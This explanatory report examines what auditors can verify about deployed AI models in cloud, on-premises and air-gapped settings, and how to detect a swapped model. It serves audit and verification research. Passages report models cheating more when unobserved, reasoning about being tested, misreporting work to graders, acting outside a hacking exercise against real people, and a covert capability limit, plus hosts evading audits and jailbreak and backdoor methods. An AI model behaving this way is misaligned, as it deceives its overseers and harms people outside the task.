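# What outside parties can verify about AI systems in cloud, on-premises and air-gapped deployment

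## Who runs a model, who wants to check it, and what there is to check

An AI model can run on the servers of the company that trained it, in another company's cloud, on a customer's own machines, or on a network with no link to the internet. Whoever controls the machines can watch what the model does and change how it runs. Everyone else has to check indirectly, and how much they can learn depends on where the model runs. For most AI systems, this group includes regulators, customers and independent auditors, and sometimes the company that trained the model.

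Two military deployments drew public attention to this problem in February 2026. OpenAI announced that it would supply models to the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) for classified work, with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates, so the company could "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Anthropic's model Claude had served US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, but once a Claude model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's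 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract, and it had no technical means to enforce those terms.

The two companies disagreed about how much this difference mattered. OpenAI argued that its layers of safeguards protect better than a usage policy alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that the safety layer in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". The government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that the company had a back door into deployed models. In August 2026 the district court found no such access and struck down the designation. A month later an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority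 worried that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down during an operation, which could presumably happen without a live connection to Anthropic. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been moving OpenAI's and Google's models onto classified networks, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk.

Judging whether OpenAI can verify what Anthropic could not requires knowing what a running model consists of and where it leaves traces.

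### One request, from user to answer

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Inference is the use of those weights to produce an answer from an input. A safety classifier is a separate model or detector that scores prompts, outputs or internal activity for signs of misuse and may block or flag what it scores. The safety stack is the full set of protections around a deployed model: its safety training, classifiers, monitoring, and enforcement after an alert, such as closing an account. A usage log records who sent what, when, and what came back.

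Only some of these safeguards are part of the model itself. Safety training is in the weights, so it goes wherever the file goes. Classifiers are separate software that somebody has to install, update and leave switched on, and a usage policy is a promise by the customer.

Suppose an adviser at a financial firm asks an assistant, built on another company's model, to move a client's savings into a new fund.

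1. The firm's application puts together the full input: the adviser's words, a set of standing instructions called the system prompt, and any documents that the application pulls from the firm's files. The firm can log all of it.
2. The request reaches the machines that run the model. Software there checks the account and normally records the time, the account and the length of the request, if only for billing.
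3. A classifier scores the input. It may stop the request at this point, and it can write its score to a log either way.
4. The chips compute the answer. The intermediate values (activations) and the model's short-term working memory of the conversation exist for moments, and operators rarely save them, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out.
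5. The model calls a tool, here the firm's trading system. The call leaves a trace in the assistant's logs and another in the trading system's own books.
6. A classifier may score the answer before it goes back to the adviser. The provider then keeps the prompt and answer for some period, or discards them at once if the customer has a contract setting known as zero data retention.

One request can therefore leave half a dozen records across at least two organisations, and outsiders see none of them unless someone hands them over. For example, Anthropic built a monitor for Claude Gov, the military version of Claude, that records a risk score for each prompt (step 3), but the district court found that Anthropic cannot read the scores and that the monitor cannot intervene.

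### Who holds the weights, the logs and the controls

The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is whoever controls the machines it runs on, and may be the developer, a cloud company, a contractor or the customer. The common arrangements differ in what the developer and the operator each hold.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who holds the logs | Who can change the software |
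|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run | The developer | The developer; the customer keeps records of its own application | The developer, at any time |
| Cloud-hosted | The cloud company, as a copy | The cloud company; the developer gets what the service passes on | The cloud company, with new versions from the developer |
| On-premises | The customer | The customer | The customer; the developer only if the customer lets it in |
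| Air-gapped | Whoever runs the isolated network | The same party | The same party, with updates carried in by a controlled transfer |
| Edge device (a phone, vehicle or drone that runs the model itself) | Whoever has the device | The device, until someone collects them | Whoever can reach the device |

In the first row, the developer sees nearly everything and the customer has to trust it. Further down the table, the developer has to trust the customer. A customer who holds the weights can, with enough skill, retrain the model or run it without its classifiers, and the developer may never find out. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its weights for anyone to copy, the developer does not know who is running it.

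Cloud hosting is harder to classify than the table suggests, because whether a developer can see how customers use its model in another company's cloud depends on the model, the settings and possibly the region. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, AWS copies each developer's model into accounts that only AWS can enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts and outputs. Some developers require a person to review what customers do with their models, and *Data retention*, another AWS page, describes a Bedrock setting in which AWS does this review itself and shares nothing with the developer. Another version of that page describes a setting under which AWS does pass prompts and outputs to the developer, and which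 customers must accept to use certain models. The first version, on AWS's European site, marks that setting as legacy.

A cloud, which is a pool of shared computers that customers rent instead of owning, can also be air-gapped. AWS opened its first air-gapped commercial cloud for classified work in 2014, and it also calls its Secret Region "an air-gapped cloud". When AWS added a second top-secret region, Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) defined "air-gapped" as shut off from the rest of the internet. The air-gapped row of the table therefore overlaps with the two above it, because a network can be air-gapped regardless of who owns the hardware.

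A "cloud-only" deployment rules out edge devices, and OpenAI relied on that point when it argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. It does not establish that any signal travels from a classified network back to OpenAI's offices. If the network is isolated, the classifiers have to run inside it, and whatever they record stays there until someone with a security clearance reads it. OpenAI promised to keep cleared staff "in the loop", but did not specify in its announcement which logs they may read or what they may report to colleagues without clearance.

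### Two kinds of third party

People use "third party" for two different roles. The district court's order mentions "third-party cloud providers" that test each new Claude model before the military approves it. Those companies are operators, or work alongside the operator, and have a stake in the deployment. In writing on audits, the phrase means nearly the opposite. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for independent assessors free of commercial and political influence from the company they examine.

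Cen and Alur (2024) define third-party auditors more narrowly in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. In their terms, an internal auditor belongs to the organization being audited, an external auditor is an independent party that the organization hires, and a third-party auditor is someone the organization has not hired, such as a regulator or a journalist. An evaluation firm hired by a developer would therefore be an external auditor, however independent its judgement.

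In this report, the operator is whoever runs a model, and an auditor is someone who checks it and is independent of both the developer and the operator. An outside party is anyone who wants to check a system without running it. This includes a developer whose model is on somebody else's machines, as happened to Anthropic with Claude. Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* recounts that Claude reached the defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir and AWS, so there was more than one insider.

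Auditing proposals have mostly dealt with developers. Brundage and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that only deploy models built by others. They reasonably argue that developers control a model's basic capabilities and behaviour, but add that sensitive settings also need assessments of the deployment. When a model runs on a contractor's servers, even a thorough audit of the developer can miss what the contractor has switched off.

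### Four questions about a deployed model

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. "Is the model safe?" is too broad for an outside party to check. The specific claims about a deployed model fall under four questions.

- **Which model is running?** The name on the contract may not match the weights on the machine. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and some of the agency's prompts met with refusals until Anthropic and its partners sorted it out.
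- **Are its safeguards on?** The right weights may run with a classifier missing, out of date, or set to record and never block. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene in real time; Claude Gov's monitor cannot.
- **What is it used for?** Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to rule out belongs here. A request to summarise a hundred phone records may be lawful foreign intelligence or part of a domestic surveillance programme, and the text of the request may not reveal which.
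- **How does it behave?** A model may make mistakes, carry hidden biases or act against its instructions while the operator uses it entirely properly. The Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic raised this worry when it warned of "hidden biases or backdoors".

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. OpenAI's plan to run and update its own classifiers bears most directly on the second question, while its red lines concern the third. Using classifiers to check whether the red lines are respected assumes that a classifier can recognise forbidden use from what passes through it. The Pentagon and its cloud companies test a new Claude model before deployment by comparing its responses with baselines and with human answers. These tests address the fourth question but not the third.

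### Levels of access

What an auditor can conclude also depends on how much of the system they can access.

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens the weights and internal activity in full.
- Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, logs, training data and staff, and an auditor may have it with or without any of the others.

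Researchers draw the line between black-box and grey-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as grey-box material, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows that black-box evaluators sometimes see it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for the logs, prompts and tool records that a company has when it deploys a model whose weights it cannot inspect. Researchers also disagree about how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous one needs more.

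Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators can have very little time. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so the paper proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

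Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case similar to the adviser's request above. A financial firm's assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the firm's files, instructions hidden in an input, a model update, or weak controls on the trading tool. The firm can trace logs and documents but cannot inspect the model's internals. The developer can test whether the training data was poisoned. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the cause by probing the system from outside, with much less confidence.

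These levels work better for examining a model than for examining a deployment. Anthropic trained Claude Gov and can presumably study its own copy however it likes, which is white-box access. It has less than black-box access to the copies running on military networks, because it cannot send them prompts. What it learns from its own copy applies to those copies only if the military is running the same weights with the same safeguards.

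## What tests through a remote interface can show

An auditor with black-box access usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), the same connection that customers' software uses. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside auditors often get only this access, and only if the developer agrees. These tests mostly show how a model behaves. They provide less evidence about which model is running or what people use it for.

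An auditor might want to know how often the financial firm's assistant moves a client's money without approval. The auditor collects prompts like the ones advisers type, some with the client's approval and some without. The auditor sends each prompt several times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may handle the same request correctly one time and wrongly the next. A grader, either a person or another model with written criteria, marks each answer as a pass or a failure. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests.

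Grading is a common source of error. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Automated graders flagged a few runs, and peralice at first thought the flags were mistakes because the model's account of its work looked honest. On closer reading, the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the model's code, and the difference mattered. If a grader misses half of all failures, the measured failure rate will be half the true rate.

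### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent tests and the system passes them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the largest *p* for which that chance is at least 5%, the conventional threshold. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

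| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The right-hand column gives upper limits, and the system may never fail. But after 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester still cannot tell a system that never fails from one that fails several hundred times a day.

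The tests also have to be independent. An auditor who sends 100 prompts 30 times each gets 3,000 answers, but if failures depend mainly on what the prompt is about, those answers provide little more evidence than 100 tests would, and the ceiling on the failure rate is nearer 3% than 0.1%.

Evaluators can afford to ask a model thousands of short questions, but not to run thousands of long tasks in which it works as an agent with tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise 43 times, and that in nine runs (21%) the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 11% and 35%. Even if none of the 43 runs had included such actions, a rate of nearly 7% would still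 have been possible. Larger samples are getting harder to run. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from both rising computing costs and the pace of new models.

### When tests differ from real use

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test prompts resemble those the system gets in real use. The operator holds the usage logs, so auditors have to guess what people ask, and Casper and colleagues point out that these guesses bias the result. A developer who knows the test questions can bias it further by correcting the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

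Some failures appear only on inputs that testers would not think to try. A model with a backdoor, for example, may misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Correct answers to three thousand prompts without that phrase provide no evidence about whether the model has such a backdoor.

Attackers search for such inputs, so an average failure rate is a poor measure of how well a system resists attack. Auditors can search too, but if they find nothing, it is hard to quantify what that shows about the system. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. That is real evidence, but mostly of what those particular testers could find. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had made progress towards a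 universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

### When a model recognises a test

The rule also depends on the model acting the same way in tests as in use. In one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

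A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results only if it changes the model's behaviour, and few experiments have measured this directly. In one by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that invited cheating, but in 7% when an added line told it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the effect is general, an auditor whose prompts are recognisable as tests could understate a failure rate nearly fivefold.

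Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how investigators reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behaviour tests using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious, because *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified attacks on real people by reasoning that they were part of a simulation.

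A black-box auditor can repeat peralice's comparison by sending the same prompts with and without an obvious sign of a test. This measures the effect of the sign, but not the effect of a suspicion of being tested that the model already has and never writes down, because that suspicion would affect both sets of answers.

### When the tester does not know what it tested

Even a well-designed test can measure a different system from the one the tester intended. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival). At launch, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that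 users would see a notice.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that professional testers had trouble telling Fable 5's answers from Opus 4.8's. Anthropic's coding tool showed the switch between models in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had chosen to send it on to Opus 4.8. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93%, second among all models, when Opus 4.8 filled in, and at 56%, or 94th, when refusals counted as failures.

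Neither score is wrong, but they measure different things. The first estimates what a customer gets from the whole service, and the second estimates what Fable 5 itself will answer. Neither shows what the underlying model can do, because the classifiers block many of the prompts that would reveal it. Switching the classifiers off makes it possible to test those capabilities, but the results then don't describe the system the public uses. This limitation applies to AISI's hacking exercise, which sensibly measured the model's capabilities without the public version's cyber safeguards.

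Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction that deliberately weakened its answers when it detected work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). By the arithmetic above, an auditor would need about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of triggering the restriction at least once, and would then have to notice that one answer was worse than it should have been. Critics learned of the restriction from a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible.

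Results also go out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then the weaker model was Opus 5. A biology test from June therefore describes a combination of model, classifier and fallback that customers could no longer use by August, although the product had the same name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes further changes to the classifiers.

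A useful test report has to record the date, the model version, the safeguards in force and how the tester handled refusals. Testers also assume that the host is honest about which model it serves, and checking that requires separate tests.

### What a look inside adds

Casper and colleagues argue that problems like these come with black-box access and that better prompts will not remove them. They note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The 3/*n* rule also depends on such assumptions. The number it gives is precise, but it is valid only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not respond differently to them, and the auditor cannot confirm either condition from the answers alone.

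They also object that a black-box auditor cannot examine the parts of a system separately. For instance, a refusal from Fable 5 shows what the classifier did but not what the model would have answered. Asking the system to explain itself helps little, because the reasons a language model gives for an answer often do not match how it reached that answer.

Even limited internal information makes testing more efficient. A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. If an auditor can also see the probability of each possible next word, one query may reveal a small chance of a bad answer that a black-box auditor might need hundreds of samples to detect. Charnock and colleagues mention using these probabilities to make capability estimates less noisy.

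White-box access allows much stronger attacks because software can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish that no human tester would type. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using an open model whose weights they had, and then found that the attacks worked on the closed models. Black-box auditors can do the same, which somewhat weakens the argument for white-box access, but they cannot count on an attack carrying over.

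Internal activity can also provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is difficult to get from answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but white-box access also allows them to check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one. If it does not, the model has nothing to base the pandering on. However, a failed search may only mean that the tool was too weak. Casper and colleagues concede that such tools are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

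Another white-box method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Safety training can hide a dangerous ability without removing it, and a small number of new examples may bring it back. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can test how easily this happens. This test matters most for on-premises deployments and open-weight models, where customers can also fine-tune the model.

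Deeper access also helps testers find the causes of a system's behaviour. Black-box tests could confirm that the invented financial assistant was steering clients towards a fraudulent product, but finding out why would require access to the weights, the training data or the firm's files.

### The case for black-box tests as a minimum

Cen and Alur start from the problem of auditing many different systems. Because a black-box test does not depend on how a system works inside, a regulator can run the same test on competing products and keep using it after a developer changes its training methods. The developer need not reveal its code or data, and the auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen. The test results are definitely attributable to the system, whereas documents or source code leave more room for argument about what the system does.

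One proposal, by analogy with the burden of proof in law, is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that starts from a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. The choice of presumption can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose a system may fail on at most 0.1% of requests, and the auditor runs 3,000 tests. If the law presumes that the system breaks this rule, the developer can clear it only if it passes every test, because even one failure leaves too much doubt at the 95% level. If the law presumes that the system complies, the auditor needs at least seven failures to show otherwise. With one to six failures, the presumption decides the outcome.

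Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and may not supply the evidence a court needs. For some audits they would add word probabilities or other information, but they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears. Black-box tests suit questions about frequency, such as how often the assistant mishandles an ordinary request. But they are weak evidence that a rare and serious failure does not exist, and on this point Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument.

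### Deeper access through a secured interface

An auditor can examine a model's internals without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which the auditor sends analysis programs to the developer's servers, which run them on the real model and return only the results. An early and limited example is OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which let customers retrain the model without seeing its weights. Another proposal is to give auditors a mock model and mock data for writing their tests, which would then be run on the real model and data.

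The hard part is deciding which results may leave the server. Some combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Charnock and colleagues note that even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that the machine's owner cannot read, could protect both sides' secrets. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and easier to use before anyone can rely on them for large models.

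In practice, remote access has expanded in smaller steps. Charnock and colleagues cite evaluations from 2025 in which outsiders could read a model's written reasoning and had more time than before. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 10 business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and could also read its reasoning (METR, 2026). METR's tests only supplemented information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot over the API and refers readers to a later assessment for which it had "much more internal information". In both cases, METR drafted the summary and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off.

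Reading a model's reasoning gives outside parties much less access than running programs on its internal activity. Brundage and colleagues described outside access to model internals as "highly limited" in January 2026. So far, outside parties have gained more from information that developers share and, in a few cases, from auditors having access similar to that of staff.

### Where there is no remote interface

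None of these tests work on an air-gapped system, because an auditor outside the network cannot send it prompts. The closest substitute is to test another copy of the model on a connected machine, as Anthropic can with its own copy of Claude Gov, but this cannot establish that the isolated copy matches the tested one. The copies can also diverge if only one is updated. If someone had installed Fable 5 on an isolated network at its June launch, the network would still be running the June biology classifier unless someone had also brought in the August one.

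The auditor also would not know what to ask. The logs stay inside the network with the model, so test prompts for a classified deployment are guesses about work the auditor may not be allowed to know about. If the copy outside the network answered three thousand of these prompts without a failure, the result would put an upper limit on that copy's failure rate for the guessed prompts.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that a black-box investigator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see anything beyond inputs and outputs. On an air-gapped network, an auditor needs that cooperation even to test inputs and outputs. Someone with access has to carry the prompts in, run them and bring out whatever answers the security rules allow, and the auditor has to trust that person's account of which system produced them.

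## How to establish which model and which safeguards are running

A company that runs someone else's model for paying customers (a host) can save money by secretly running something cheaper. It can use a smaller or older model, or it can quantize the right one, which means storing the weights less precisely, for instance with 4 bits each instead of 16. Doing this on only some requests makes the change harder to notice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

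Mismatches can also be accidental, even when the developer operates the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

An outside party can compare the host's answers with answers from the true weights, or ask for an attestation, which is a record of the loaded software signed by the host's chips. Comparing answers requires little help from the host but reveals almost nothing about safeguards. Attestation can also cover the safeguards, but it requires the host's cooperation and hardware that the host cannot tamper with.

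### Comparing two sets of answers

Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, added a line to the system prompt telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, and the models mostly identified themselves as Llama. Without that line, the models gave their family name and developer but could not reliably state their size or whether they had been quantized. Benchmarks are not much better at detecting quantization. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

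*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

1. The auditor picks some prompts, such as the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages, and runs the true weights on a trusted machine to collect 10 continuations of each.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host, with the same settings, and collects another 10 continuations of each.
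3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two texts have the same character.
4. The program averages these counts within the reference set, within the host's set, and between the sets. The test statistic is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
5. To learn how large the statistic gets by luck, the program shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

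Suppose reference answers match each other at an average of 30% of positions, the host's answers match each other at 32%, and answers from different sets match at 26%. The statistic is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.10. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

With 10 answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of catching a real difference, was 77% against quantized models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It nearly always detected a swap to a model from a different family, but it caught swaps between closely related Llama models only about three times in four.

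In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, all selling access to Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11, some of which were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's services passed, and the paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded that company. The test can't be used to tell why a service was flagged. The cause might be quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the host's software.

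The same approach works on other kinds of output. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often an agent picks each of several tools, which would suit the financial firm's assistant. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the reasoning summaries that some services display.

### Why a partial swap is harder to catch

A host that expects an audit can mix answers from the advertised model with answers from one that is cheaper to run. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with those of its 8-bit version, the two-sample test detected the swap about 5% of the time, which was no better than its false-alarm rate.

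Suppose 50% of the genuine model's answers to some prompt begin with "The", compared with 70% of the substitute's. If the host sends every request to the substitute, the share that the auditor observes rises by 20 percentage points. If the host sends only a fraction *p* of requests there, the share rises by 20 × *p* points, so diverting 10% of requests raises it from 50% to 52%.

The observed share also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√*n* over *n* answers. Keeping both false alarms and misses at 5% requires a gap of about 3.3 standard deviations, so *n* must be about 2.7 divided by the square of the gap. A gap one tenth as wide therefore needs 100 times as many answers, and the number needed grows as 1/*p*².

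The auditor needs fewer answers if some of the substitute's answers contain something that the genuine model would almost never write, because one such answer is enough to reveal the swap. If half of the substitute's answers do, the auditor needs about 6/*p* answers for a 95% chance of seeing one, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule.

| Share of requests swapped | Answers needed if the auditor compares averages | Answers needed if half the substitute's answers give it away |
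|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 6 |
| 10% | 7,000 | 60 |
| 1% | 700,000 | 600 |

The right-hand column depends on the genuine model hardly ever producing a giveaway. An audit of 60 answers keeps false alarms below 5% only if the genuine model produces a giveaway at most about once in 1,200 answers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such giveaways by asking models for random digits and strings, which each model produces with its own biases. Among 17 commercial and open models, catching swaps of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% took roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests, close to the 1/*p* rule. These figures come from comparing honest and diluted batches without a fixed limit on false alarms. The audit they would deploy has such a limit, and the number of requests it needed again grew as 1/*p*². With 80 requests, it caught a 30% swap 85% of the time. That figure excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were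 too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related.

The table also assumes that the host treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe hosts that recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. Such a host may easily spot an auditor who asks for random digits 80 times.

### Telling a swap from an honest difference

Hosts running the right model can still give different answers because they choose their own temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks its words), repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. Zhang and colleagues could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts of one open-weight model, so a test that flags every difference would flag nearly every host, including those running the right model.

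*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that a host's settings shift all of its answers together, while a partial model swap adds a few odd ones. The test uses ordinary prompts and requires a copy of the claimed model's weights. It measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) in the host's answer.

The surprise *s* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. The model's probabilities also give an expected surprise *H* and a variance *σ*² at each position. The score of a whole answer is *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*², which is usually near zero for a genuine answer. The auditor then finds the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero on average, which corrects for most of the effect of the host's settings. The auditor counts the answers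 that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. Mei and colleagues set the threshold by running the true model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which gave between five and eight such answers in 200.

They tried the test on 26 apparently honest services, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. One audit took 200 requests and a few minutes on one chip, and cost less than 16 cents in fees. When they calibrated Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it had no power to detect a host that swapped the model on 10% of requests. The new test's power depended heavily on the substitute. The table shows the chance of catching a host that sells Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, but answers 10% of requests with something else.

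| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last row shows the worst result in the paper. Even with 400 requests and a 25% swap, the test caught that substitute only 7% of the time on long answers. An operator that keeps some machines on an old version after a safety update could be similarly hard to detect.

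Auditors also have to judge which settings to count as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the calibration, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits of short answers. With the penalties included, the test still flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in at least 79% of audits. Several hosts that ran 4-bit versions passed on short answers, so the test is a poor check on quantization.

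### Replaying the host's computation

If an auditor with the weights reruns a request and checks for an identical answer, even an honest host can fail the test, because computers round numbers and the order in which a chip adds them changes the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers over 1,000 runs of the same prompt, with all deliberate randomness switched off.

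Token-DiFR, a method for checking which model a host is running, tolerates the small differences that rounding causes. Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate these numbers, feed the host's answer through the true weights and work out which token should have had the highest total at each position. Over 98% of tokens match when the host is honest. When a token doesn't match, the auditor records how far its total fell below the highest, then averages these shortfalls over many tokens. Rounding usually produces small shortfalls, while the wrong weights produce larger or more frequent ones.

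In more than 99.9% of comparisons using 300 tokens, a 4-bit version had a higher average shortfall than the genuine model. Detecting subtler changes, such as a coarser format for the model's short-term memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest comparison group ran on a mixture of chips, the basic version of the method could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one model.

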